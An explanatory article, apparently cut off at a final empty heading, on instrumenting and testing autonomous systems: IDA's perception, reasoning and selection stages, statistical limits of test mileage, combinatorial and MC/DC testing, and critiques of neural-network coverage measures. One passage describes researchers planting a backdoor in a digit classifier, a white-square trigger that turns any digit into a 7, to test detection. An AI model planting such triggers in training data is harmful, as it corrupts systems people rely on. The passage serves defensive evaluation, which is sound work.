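# Measuring the internal decision-making of autonomous systems to diagnose failures

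## What does it mean to instrument a machine's decision-making?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that interprets its surroundings and chooses actions without continuous human control. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, some weapons and programs that browse the web for a user are examples. When such a system does something wrong, outside observers usually see only the wrong action. To learn why, testers have to record what happened inside the software that made the decision. Defence researchers in the United States call this practice cognitive instrumentation.

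Suppose a radar watches for threats on the ground, and its software alerts a human operator to anything important. In testing, the operator keeps missing one type of threat. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) lists five possible reasons. The radar may not detect the threat. The software may misclassify it, or classify it correctly but conclude that this kind of target needs no alert. The software may also choose a poor way of giving the alert. Or the alert may appear exactly as designed, and the operator overlooks it. Several of these can happen together. Each leads to the same missed threat but needs a different repair.

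### Perception, reasoning and selection

Sparrow and his co-authors at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, divide a machine's decision into three stages. Perception interprets the inputs, reasoning draws conclusions from them, and selection chooses an action. In the radar case, misclassifying the threat is a failure of perception, wrongly concluding that it needs no alert is a failure of reasoning, and choosing a poor form of alert is a failure of selection. Testers also have to rule out a blind radar and an inattentive operator, which are outside the machine's decision.

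Sparrow and colleagues wrote "select" where most people would write "decide", because a machine also makes decisions in the earlier stages. It has to decide whether a sensor signal indicates an object, what kind of object, and how many there are. People rarely notice themselves making these decisions when they see a brown dog. In a machine, engineers have to build every step between a set of voltages and a statement such as "there is a dog about 12 metres away", and any of those steps can fail.

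The results go into the world model, which is the information about itself and its environment that a system uses to make decisions. The world model is the obvious thing for testers to record because it sits between the stages, and they can compare it with ground truth, an independent record of what was actually the case. If the system is wrong about the objects around it, the fault is probably in perception. If it is right about the objects but draws false conclusions about them, the fault is probably in reasoning. If its understanding is complete and correct but it still acts against its mission goals, the fault is in selection.

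This comparison is laborious because a machine's world model seldom resembles a person's, so somebody has to translate its contents before a human tester can check them. The tester also needs to know which contents matter, since an error about something the system never uses won't affect its decisions. A world model can also be accurate but inadequate, which Sparrow and colleagues called incomplete, as opposed to incorrect. They gave the example of an autonomous car that brakes using traction feedback from its wheels. It might brake much better on ice if its world model also included the temperature, the recent weather or the type of road surface. Every entry in the existing model is true, so a check for false entries finds nothing, and the repair may be an extra sensor.

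The three stages are partly a convenience. The IDA team conceded in a footnote that some kinds of AI, and people in many circumstances, have no clean divisions between them. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) describes one such system, PilotNet, which is software from the chip company Nvidia that steers a car by turning camera images directly into steering commands. PilotNet keeps no internal representation of the terrain, so analysts have no world model to compare with ground truth, and the question of whether it misperceived the road or chose badly probably has no answer. Analysts could still work out which pixels most influenced the output, and they found that PilotNet all but ignores the road surface and relies on features that indicate where the road is not. That finding is useful, but it can't be divided into perception, reasoning and selection.

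### Gauges for software

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a second IDA paper from the same year, defines cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that give a system its autonomy. It compares this to measuring temperature, pressure, voltage or torque inside a piece of hardware. Engineers testing an engine put sensors inside it as well as checking that the vehicle moves. They remove some of those sensors when testing ends and leave others in to warn the driver. Software measurements can likewise serve only the testers or become part of a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

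Instrumenting a machine's decision-making is like instrumenting an engine, up to a point. An engineer who reads an oil temperature knows what range it should be in, but nobody has equivalent ranges for a machine's reasoning. Sparrow and colleagues wrote that diagnosis would need new descriptions of what proper cognition looks like from the inside, as well as new instruments. Without such a standard, a tester can collect readings but can't tell which are abnormal.

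Software testers have long distinguished black-box testing, which observes only inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, which uses knowledge of the internal structure. White-box testers have traditionally aimed for coverage, the share of a stated set of situations or internal elements that the tests have exercised. They examine the structure to find parts that no test has reached, then write tests that reach them. The IDA team thought this would not work for advanced autonomous systems, because the state space (all possible combinations of inputs, memory, mission and environment) is far too large to test completely. They wanted to look inside the system to help assess it when full coverage is out of reach.

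In white-box testing, a test in which the car stops for a pedestrian checks one situation and some of the code. With cognitive instrumentation, the same test also gives evidence about why the car stopped. Tate explained that "working as intended" concerns the process as well as the result, because the reasons for a behaviour extrapolate to situations that nobody will test. Haugh and colleagues give the example of some image-analysis systems that had learned to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. If the test pictures have the same quirk as the training pictures, such a system scores well. A tester who discovers that it relies on brightness can predict that it will have trouble with a Russian tank in bright sunshine, without running that test.

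The argument holds only if the reading correctly identifies the system's reasons and the system keeps using the same reasons in the new situation. Both conditions need to be tested by experiment, but Tate asserted the principle in a conference briefing without testing either.

A machine's decision-making needs to be instrumented when it combines many inputs in ways that nobody can follow line by line. Many simpler machines can be checked with ordinary testing. An anti-lock braking system, for example, decides whether to pump the brakes by comparing a well-understood sensor reading with a threshold.

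### Neural networks and language-model agents

In most current systems, that trouble comes from neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f*. The output is the unit's activation:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

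The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "pedestrian" or a steering angle. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network's answers on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it produces whole passages by predicting one piece after another. A language-model agent is a program built around such a model. The program supplies a task, carries out any tool calls in the model's output (such as a web search or running code), adds the results to the text and runs the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. The agent's trace is the time-ordered record of messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. An investigator of such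 an agent can therefore study both the activations inside the network and the readable trace outside it.

Haugh and colleagues pointed out that the logic of older software served as the explanation of its behaviour. A flowchart could show why the machine did what it did. This became harder as programs grew, and machine learning made it impossible because a trained network contains no procedure to trace. Researchers can inspect every number in the network, which gives them more access than they have to a human brain, but the numbers mean almost nothing to them.

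### From measurements to explanations

Haugh and his co-authors named four things people want from an explanation of a system's behaviour. Diagnosis is finding out why the system misbehaves, as the first step towards repairing it. Prediction is forecasting what it will do in given circumstances. Bounding is finding the limits within which it performs dependably, so that its owners can write rules for its use and know where they need a runtime monitor. The fourth is trust, because people who work alongside a machine do better when they feel they understand why it acts as it does. These uses call for different explanations. A developer looking for a fault may want an account too detailed for a commander to use in the middle of a mission.

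After finding the stage that failed, an investigator still has to find the cause. A perception failure, for instance, might come from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or poor training data. In an example from Sparrow and colleagues, every picture labelled as a cat in the training set shows a house cat or a tiger. The system will probably do badly on cougars, even though its code has no bug and its design has no error.

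Diagnosis should also show developers whether there is anything to repair. The radar in their paper detects moving targets by the Doppler effect, the shift in an echo's frequency caused by the target's motion. If the radar misses fast vehicles, something is broken, since they are easy to separate from the background. With slow vehicles, raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar miss more real targets. Developers cannot determine the preferable balance from readings, because it is a judgement about operations. For a stationary vehicle against certain backgrounds, there may be no design that works within the limits of the sensor and the platform. A tester who sees only a missed target cannot tell which of these situations caused it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, there was a similar question about whether software had failed or had followed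 a deliberate trade-off.

Investigators cannot answer such questions from readings alone. Haugh and colleagues called cognitive instrumentation necessary for any valid explanation, but warned that "the measurements themselves are not the explanation." A complete description of a system's internal state is generally too complex for anyone to understand, while a small selection of readings generally omits something necessary to the explanation. Investigators have to find the smallest sufficient set and feed it into a model that people can follow. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cats. Many tricky steps lie between listing the weights in its seventeenth layer and stating that it seems to go by ears and coloration, and an investigator can make a mistake at any of them, even with perfect readings.

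The IDA paper argues that machines would still need instruments even if they could report their own reasons. Self-reporting would be simpler, and the paper considers it promising, but a self-report is another output that testers have to verify by looking at what actually happened inside the system. The paper predates the use of language-model agents, but the same point applies directly to the reasoning such an agent writes out as it works.

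### Where the method stands

In 2018 Haugh and colleagues put "instrumenting machine thinking" first in a list of ten challenges for testers, and predicted that without it diagnosis would be "slow at best and impossible at worst". They reported no trial comparing diagnosis with and without instruments, so the prediction rests on argument, though the radar example makes it plausible.

Seven years later, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) still describes cognitive instrumentation as an "emerging solution". Its advice closely follows the IDA papers. It recommends that developers build recording tools into the system and log its sensor readings, its internal representations of the environment and the paths it takes to reach decisions. Testers should then find ways to display these data, and vary the test conditions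 to see how the system responds. As in the IDA papers, the expected benefit is being able to trace a failure to perception, reasoning or decision-making, and to tell coding errors from inadequate algorithms or insufficient training data.

The department acknowledges that instrumentation has drawbacks. It complicates testing, requires costly specialised engineering, and can produce more data than anyone can handle. It also may not make the system understandable, especially where AI components are involved, so testers may need separate tools from explainable AI, a research field that tries to explain the workings of trained models in terms people can follow. Under "tools and resources", the department admits that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking and points to a 2019 survey of explainable AI. The next entry, by contrast, refers readers to a specific monitoring tool for runtime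 assurance, the practice of monitoring a system in operation and stepping in when it misbehaves, which the department calls "prominent".

The guidebook lists the challenges that each method helps to address. It lists cognitive instrumentation for ten of the fifteen challenges, including black-box components and systems that keep learning after deployment, but not for test coverage. This fits the IDA position, since testers who can see inside a system learn more from the cases they have run but do not cover any additional cases.

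The Department of Defense also limits its guidance to military systems that act physically in the world, excluding business systems and decision aids that do not. The guidance therefore does not cover a language-model agent that only handles files and messages, although such an agent can fail in as many hidden ways as the radar.

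## Can testing cover every situation, or every path through the software?

Testing cannot cover every situation, or every path through the software, for a system of any complexity. Suppose a driverless car's behaviour depends on only twenty factors, such as the weather, the road surface and the speed of the car in front, and testers allow each factor five levels. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years. Ten thousand simulators working in parallel would reduce that to about 300 years, but adding a twenty-first factor would raise it to about 1,500.

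The real state space is much larger. Speed and daylight vary continuously, not in five levels, and the car's decision also depends on what its software has stored from earlier moments. Testing every combination followed by every other would take the square of the first number, about 9 × 10²⁷ tests. Even a very small input has too many possible forms to test. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, large enough to show a handwritten digit, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible forms if each pixel can be any of 256 shades. Almost all of them look like static, but nobody has a rule that picks out the ones a camera could produce.

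Testers therefore have to sample. A sample can tell them roughly how often a system fails, but not why.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

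(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Three hundred clean trials support a claim of less than one failure in a hundred, and three million support a claim of less than one in a million. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were *p* or worse, a clean run this long would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

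In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this calculation to American road deaths. With about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and 3/*p* is 275 million miles. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. With one death, the required distance rises to about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles, and with two, to about 6.3/*p*, or 580 million.

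Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If no deaths over that distance had been attributed to the software, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the rate for human drivers. The fleet was growing quickly, so the need for more miles is by itself a temporary obstacle.

Software updates are a more lasting problem. The formula assumes a single fixed *p*, but a company that changes its software every few weeks puts a series of different systems on the road. Strictly, the count of miles restarts at zero with every release. Engineers can argue for keeping the old miles if they can show that a change affects only parking, for example. That is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining can adjust weights throughout it, and improving its behavior in one situation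 may worsen it in another. Pooling the miles from all versions gives an average record, and the current version may be better or worse than that average.

The estimate also depends on how often the cars drove in each condition. Suppose the software fails 100 times as often on ice as on a dry road, and one test mile in a thousand was icy. The average failure rate in the test is then 1.1 times the dry rate. In a colder city where one mile in ten is icy, the same software fails at 10.9 times the dry rate, about ten times the test's average. Testers could correct for this if they knew the failure rate on ice and the share of icy miles in both places, but they can't correct for conditions that nobody thought to count.

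A clean record also contains no failures for an investigator to diagnose. Testers who want to find failures have to choose which situations to test, either by steering a simulator towards rare events or by working through combinations systematically.

### Testing combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing, also called *t*-way testing, avoids the three million years of tests by covering every combination of levels for any *t* factors, rather than for all twenty. With *t* = 2, there are 190 pairs of factors and 25 combinations of levels for each pair, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. Each test sets all twenty factors, so it covers 190 of these combinations at once, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 4,750. With *t* = 3, there are 142,500 combinations, and testers need at least 125 tests. With *t* = 6, there are about 606 million combinations, and testers need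 at least 15,625 tests and in practice several times more, which a simulator can still run.

The saving depends on the assumption that failures need only a few factors to coincide. Evidence from ordinary software supports this. In a 2004 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined fault reports from medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found no failure that required more than six factors. A failure in such programs usually comes from a condition that a programmer wrote, and people rarely write conditions with seven parts. A neural network has no such limit, and its answer may depend on a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels.

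Testers also have to list the right factors. The car in the IDA example, whose world model left out temperature and recent weather, would pass a combinatorial test that left them out too. Testers also have to choose the right levels for each factor. If "fog" is a single level, a failure that occurs only below 40 metres of visibility may never come up.

Some researchers use another neural network to choose the factors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of how researchers measure coverage in neural networks, describes one such method, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers and applies combinatorial testing to them. The review reports that the method correlates strongly with fault detection. But the numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name, so a tester who finds an untested combination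 may not know what situation it represents.

### Paths through ordinary code

Testers who can read the code can instead measure how much of it their tests cover. For example, a rule might apply the brakes if an obstacle is ahead and the car is closing on it, or if the operator presses stop. The weakest coverage measures require only that the tests run every line, or that they make the rule come out both true and false. Two tests satisfy these measures, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and".

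Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Aviation authorities expect it for the most critical software in airliners. Four tests are enough for the braking rule:

| Test | Obstacle ahead | Closing on it | Stop pressed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
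| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, 1 and 3 only in the closing speed, and 3 and 4 only in the stop button. The misplaced "or" would now make the car brake in test 2, where it should not. A rule with *n* conditions typically needs about *n* + 1 tests instead of all 2ⁿ combinations. However, MC/DC cannot show that a condition is missing. If nobody wrote a condition for a pedestrian stepping in from the side, the tests can exercise the whole rule without ever involving a pedestrian.

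Code coverage means almost nothing for a neural network. The code that runs a network is only a few loops of arithmetic, and processing a single picture runs practically every line. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the same picture would give the same code coverage, because the learned behaviour is in the weights and not in the code.

A deeper problem with the old measures is that code coverage assumes inputs that exercise the same code either all cause a failure or all cause none, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out. This assumption is often reasonable for a braking rule, but it fails for neural networks, where a change too small for a person to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

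### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers responded by counting parts of the network. Neuron coverage, which Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the share of units ("neurons" is the other common word) whose activation rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = units that exceeded the threshold in some test / all units

A unit counts as covered whether it exceeded the threshold once or ten thousand times, and by a little or a lot. K-multisection coverage is finer. Testers first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest activation of each unit. They divide that range into *k* equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach:

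k-multisection coverage = sections reached, over all units / (*k* × number of units)

Other measures count neuron activations outside the range seen in training. Neuron boundary coverage counts those above the highest or below the lowest training value, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the highest.

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC to networks, treating a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover a pair of units *i* and *j* if both units change sign between the tests (from positive to not positive, or the reverse) and no other unit in *i*'s layer does. The measure is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover.

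An example network with two units shows how differently these measures behave. The first unit switches on when there is an obstacle on the left, and the second when there is one on the right. Each outputs zero when off. The steering command is the first activation minus the second, and a positive number means "steer right".

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Steering | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
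| Clear road | off | off | straight on | no |
| Obstacle on the left | on | off | right | yes |
| Obstacle on the right | off | on | left | yes |
| Obstacle across the whole lane | on | on | straight on | no |

The car passes both tests. Each unit has been on once, so neuron coverage is 100%, but the tests have covered only two of the four on/off patterns. In one of the other two patterns, the activations cancel out and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

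The same two tests give zero sign-sign coverage, because both units change between them. To cover the second unit, testers must find a case where switching it on, with the first unit unchanged, makes the steering command stop being positive. The command is positive only when the first unit is on, so they have to compare an obstacle on the left with one across the whole lane. That comparison reveals the fault, so the stricter measure works as its designers hoped in this tiny network.

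If each unit in a network outputs either zero or the weighted sum of its inputs, fixing which units are on and off reduces the whole network to one linear formula. This on/off pattern is the nearest thing a network has to a path through a program. A network of *n* such units has up to 2ⁿ patterns. Twenty units allow about a million, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns cannot occur because units share inputs. For example, a unit that switches on for obstacles within ten metres can't be on while one that switches on for obstacles within twenty metres is off. Even without the impossible patterns, a large network has far too many to test.

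Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, computed these measures with a single tool. The table gives their results for two small networks, each with its standard test set. LeNet-1 reads handwritten digits, and TinyTaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line. For sign-sign coverage, they counted groups of units instead of single units.

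| Measure | LeNet-1 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| K-multisection, *k* = 10 | 95.0% | 62.4% |
| K-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 60.2% | 43.5% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 27.6% |

The same 10,000 digit images have therefore covered LeNet-1 completely or hardly at all, depending on the measure and its settings. At a threshold of zero, neuron coverage is nearly useless for comparing test sets. Usman and colleagues reached 100% coverage of a digit-reading network with 800 images from a single digit class. In the same experiment, sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% even with images from all ten classes. Most of the other measures scored higher when the images came from more classes.

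Low scores are also hard to interpret. In TinyTaxiNet, about a third of the units never switched on. Usman and colleagues suspect the test set, which came from a simulator and may lack variety. But elsewhere in the paper they discuss a unit that no test switched on, and note that either the tests are poor or the network does not need the unit. Coverage alone does not show which is true, and the answer determines whether to collect more tests or remove the unit.

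### Do well-covered test sets find more faults?

The argument for neuron coverage is that it helps testers find faults. Researchers who proposed the early measures supported this by showing that coverage rose when they added adversarial inputs to an ordinary test set. Adversarial inputs are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that the enlarged set contained twice as many inputs, and that more inputs of any sort tend to raise coverage. They checked this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Five thousand ordinary photographs gave k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial photographs raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones instead raised it to 64.5%.

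In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared test sets of the same size. They took nine combinations of network and data, including networks for images, speech and steering a car, and mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. For each way of generating adversarial inputs, they made 500 test sets at each of three sizes. If coverage reflects a test set's power to reveal errors, sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. They measured this relationship with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The five coverage measures that count neurons showed no consistent positive correlation of even moderate strength.

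Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that the main experiment excluded it. A smaller experiment measured it on one network, using one attack method and 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.54, which is very unlikely to be due to chance across 200 sets. This result shows that we shouldn't assume the relationship is positive, but one network and one attack are too few to show that it is negative in general.

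Code coverage is also a mixed indicator of how well tests find faults in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues cite research on Java programs in which the correlation between the two was only low to moderate once the number of tests was held constant.

They had better results with surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019. It is based on how much the activations for a test input differ from those the network produced on its training data. In the likelihood-based version, an input is surprising if the training data seldom produced similar activations. The distance-based version takes the distance from the input's activations to those of the nearest training example of the same class, and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. Testers divide the range of surprise into sections and count how many the test inputs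 reach. Engineers can also use the surprise measure to trigger an alarm during operation.

Likelihood-based coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for more than half of the nine combinations. For the two steering networks, its correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors was between 0.69 and 0.97 when the test sets included images with altered lighting or added patches. With ordinary images only, the correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.01. Chen and colleagues explain that ordinary test sets contain few errors and the share barely varies between sets, which leaves little for coverage to correlate with. But coverage may also rise because the images were altered, whether or not the network has a fault there. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a tester who wants to find failures on real roads needs to know which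 is right.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then tested ordinary images alone and counted faults instead of wrong answers. Many wrong answers may have the same cause, so they grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They evaluated every measure in 30 configurations, using six combinations of network and dataset and five test set sizes. The table shows how many of those configurations had a positive and statistically significant correlation between the measure and the number of faults.

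| Measure | Configurations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage (units among the most active in their layer) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 |

The seven coverage measures together succeeded in 18 of 210 attempts. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would give about five positive results in 210 attempts, so there may be a weak relationship, but testers could not rely on it.

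Geometric diversity does not look inside the tested network at all. A separate image network turns each picture into a row of numbers, and the rows form a matrix *V*. The diversity of a test set *S* is

*G*(*S*) = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

For two pictures, the score is the squared area of the parallelogram that their rows span. Similar pictures have rows pointing in nearly the same direction, so the parallelogram is thin and the score is low. For more pictures, the area becomes a volume.

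This result counts against the expectation that internal measurements are more informative than external ones, but the comparison may favour diversity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues formed their fault clusters partly from image features, so a test set with widely spread features will naturally fall into more clusters. They acknowledge that they could validate the clusters only indirectly, by retraining the networks. The possible bias towards diversity does not affect the coverage results, although clusters very unlike the real faults could have hidden a relationship between coverage and faults.

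### The case for better measures

Defenders of internal coverage can answer that researchers have judged it by the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues argue in their review that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults. A test set made entirely of adversarial inputs may cause many errors and still leave most normal behaviour unexamined, so a good coverage measure need not give it a high score. This weakens the −0.54 result as evidence against coverage, but it doesn't explain why coverage did so badly on ordinary images, where Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted distinct faults.

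Internal measures detect some things that accuracy does not. Usman and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit-reading network by adding a small white square to 600 of its 60,000 training images, so that the network would read any digit with the square as a 7. On clean images it was 98.6% accurate. When they replaced up to 10% of a clean test set with images containing the square, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose, but neuron coverage and the MC/DC measures did not. Accuracy also fell, but only because the testers had put the square into the tests. A tester who did not know about the square would have no such images and would see nothing unusual in coverage or accuracy.

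The most ambitious recent measure is Neural Coverage, or NLC, which Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. They objected that thresholds and sections are arbitrary, and that units in a layer work together and should not be counted one by one. Their measure uses the covariance between units, which is large when two activations rise and fall together over the test set. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, or how widely its activation spreads. For a layer of *m* units, they add up the absolute values of all *m*² covariances and divide by *m*²:

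NLC of a layer = (1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the researchers' experiments, test sets that they considered more varied or more likely to reveal faults scored higher, and NLC matched the expected order better than the older measures did.

Kim and colleagues reply that this is not coverage. If a unit gives activations of +10 and −10 in two tests, its variance is 100. Two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, reduce the variance to 62.5, so more testing lowers the score. Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this, and their software ignores any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. In the opposite order, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues ran standard test sets in 20 random orders on six combinations of network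 and data. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network, so a measure meant to reflect all layers mostly reflects one. NLC also has no maximum, so testers don't know when to stop. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, because some quite different patterns of correlation have the same sum but different determinants. Geometric diversity uses the same operation, which here would be applied to the activations of the tested network. They concede that using the determinant would not fix the other problems.

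Their criticism of Yuan's experiments is less decisive. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than one whose images had received adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues made 101 damaged versions of a network and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary set exposed 44 and the altered set 46. This shows that the assumed order can fail, but a difference of two is weak evidence of which set is better. Two of the five reviewers, Kim and Yoo, had also helped to invent surprise coverage, a rival measure, though readers can check the arithmetic about +10 and −10.

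Both sides would benefit from a collection of real faults from working networks, which Kim and colleagues say the field still lacks. Without it, researchers test their measures on adversarial inputs, clusters of errors or artificial damage, and the choice can change how the measures rank.

### Language models

A language model has units and activations, so testers can compute the same measures on it, but the figures are even harder to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only twenty tokens. The network runs once per token, so one long answer may involve thousands of runs, and simple neuron coverage can reach its maximum before a tester has tried many different tasks. An agent's input also includes whatever its tools return.

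K-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage can also be difficult to use because they require the activations that the network produces on its training data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that testers often have neither the training data nor the internals when another company supplies the network. Outside testers of commercial language models are normally in this position. Geometric diversity requires neither, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried it only on images. For text, testers would first need another way to turn inputs into numbers, and would then have to check again that diverse test sets find more faults.

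## What can be recorded inside an autonomous system, and what does recording cost?

Testers can record a great deal inside an autonomous system if its designers built it in stages that pass readable results to one another. For example, a driverless car travelling at 15 metres a second might detect something at the roadside 40 metres ahead using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The reading sets off a series of computations, and testers can record the result of each one.

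| Recording point | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Raw input | 60 laser returns from about 40 metres ahead, with their times |
| Detected objects | Pedestrian, confidence 0.62; cyclist, 0.31 |
| Tracks | Object 17, present in the last eight scans, moving towards the lane at 1.4 m/s |
| Predicted paths | Object 17 enters the car's lane in 2.5 seconds, probability 0.7 |
| Candidate plans and costs | Keep speed, 90; swerve left, 35; brake at 3 m/s², 12 |
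| Chosen action | Brake at 3 m/s² |
| Fallback status | Emergency braking ready, not triggered |
| Software version | Build number of the program and of its trained weights |

A track links detections from separate scans that seem to belong to the same object, which lets the software estimate the object's speed. A plan's cost combines factors such as collision risk, delay and discomfort into one number, and the software carries out the plan with the lowest cost.

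Rejected plans are worth keeping. If the car had swerved instead of braking, they would show whether the software scored braking poorly or never generated a braking plan, which the swerve alone can't show. The fallback status shows whether the car followed the planner's choice or an emergency system overrode it. Without the software version, investigators may examine a program that wasn't in the car.

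Sparrow and colleagues wrote that testers instrumenting perception need both the sensor outputs that enter the perception software and the changes that follow in the world model. *Autonomics* (2019), a paper on the engineering foundations of autonomous systems, calls for test logs that also describe the external environment. This description is the ground truth, which the car cannot supply. Testers can independently measure the position of a pedestrian dummy on a test track, but on a public road they often have to reconstruct a pedestrian's position from the same sensor data whose interpretation is in doubt.

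Software like PilotNet, which turns images directly into steering commands, has only activations to record, not objects, tracks or candidate plans. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA paper, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out that it isn't clear what to record in such a network beyond its input and output, because nobody knows which units matter. They favour hybrid designs, which use neural networks within each stage but pass readable results between stages. For example, one network might find edges in an image, the next join the edges into shapes, and a third name the object. The results passed between stages are then natural things to record.

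### Clocks and replay

Records from different parts of a car are hard to combine unless the parts' clocks agree. At 15 metres a second, a disagreement of 50 milliseconds shifts the car's apparent position by 75 centimetres. A disagreement can also make an effect appear to precede its cause. If the planning computer's clock is 30 milliseconds behind the perception computer's, a braking command that came 20 milliseconds after a detection appears in the log 10 milliseconds before it. An investigator might then look for another reason the car braked.

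If a run was recorded well, testers can replay it by feeding the recorded inputs to the same version of the software. They can then take measurements that nobody thought of during the original run, or change one input and see whether the decision changes. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, they can store only the inputs and recompute everything else when they need it.

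The inputs have to be exact. Porter and colleagues decided against having people write down the test conditions, partly because of the workload but also because two situations that a person would describe identically may be quite different inputs for the machine. Even exact sensor data may not be enough, because in many robots the result also depends on the order in which messages arrive, which depends on how the operating system shares out the processor. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) describes an earlier case in which a mobile robot avoided obstacles inconsistently because its sensor processing and motion control were not synchronised. The effect varied with the operating system's scheduling, so replaying the sensor data alone might have reproduced the fault on one attempt and not the next.

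A recording also contains only what the sensors picked up during the original run. Porter and colleagues note that a drone that has trouble recognising an object could fly to a better angle. A recording would not contain the view from there. Replay therefore works well for a classifier that passively receives images, but testers need a simulator or another live run for a system whose actions change what it sees next.

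### Data volumes, samples and events

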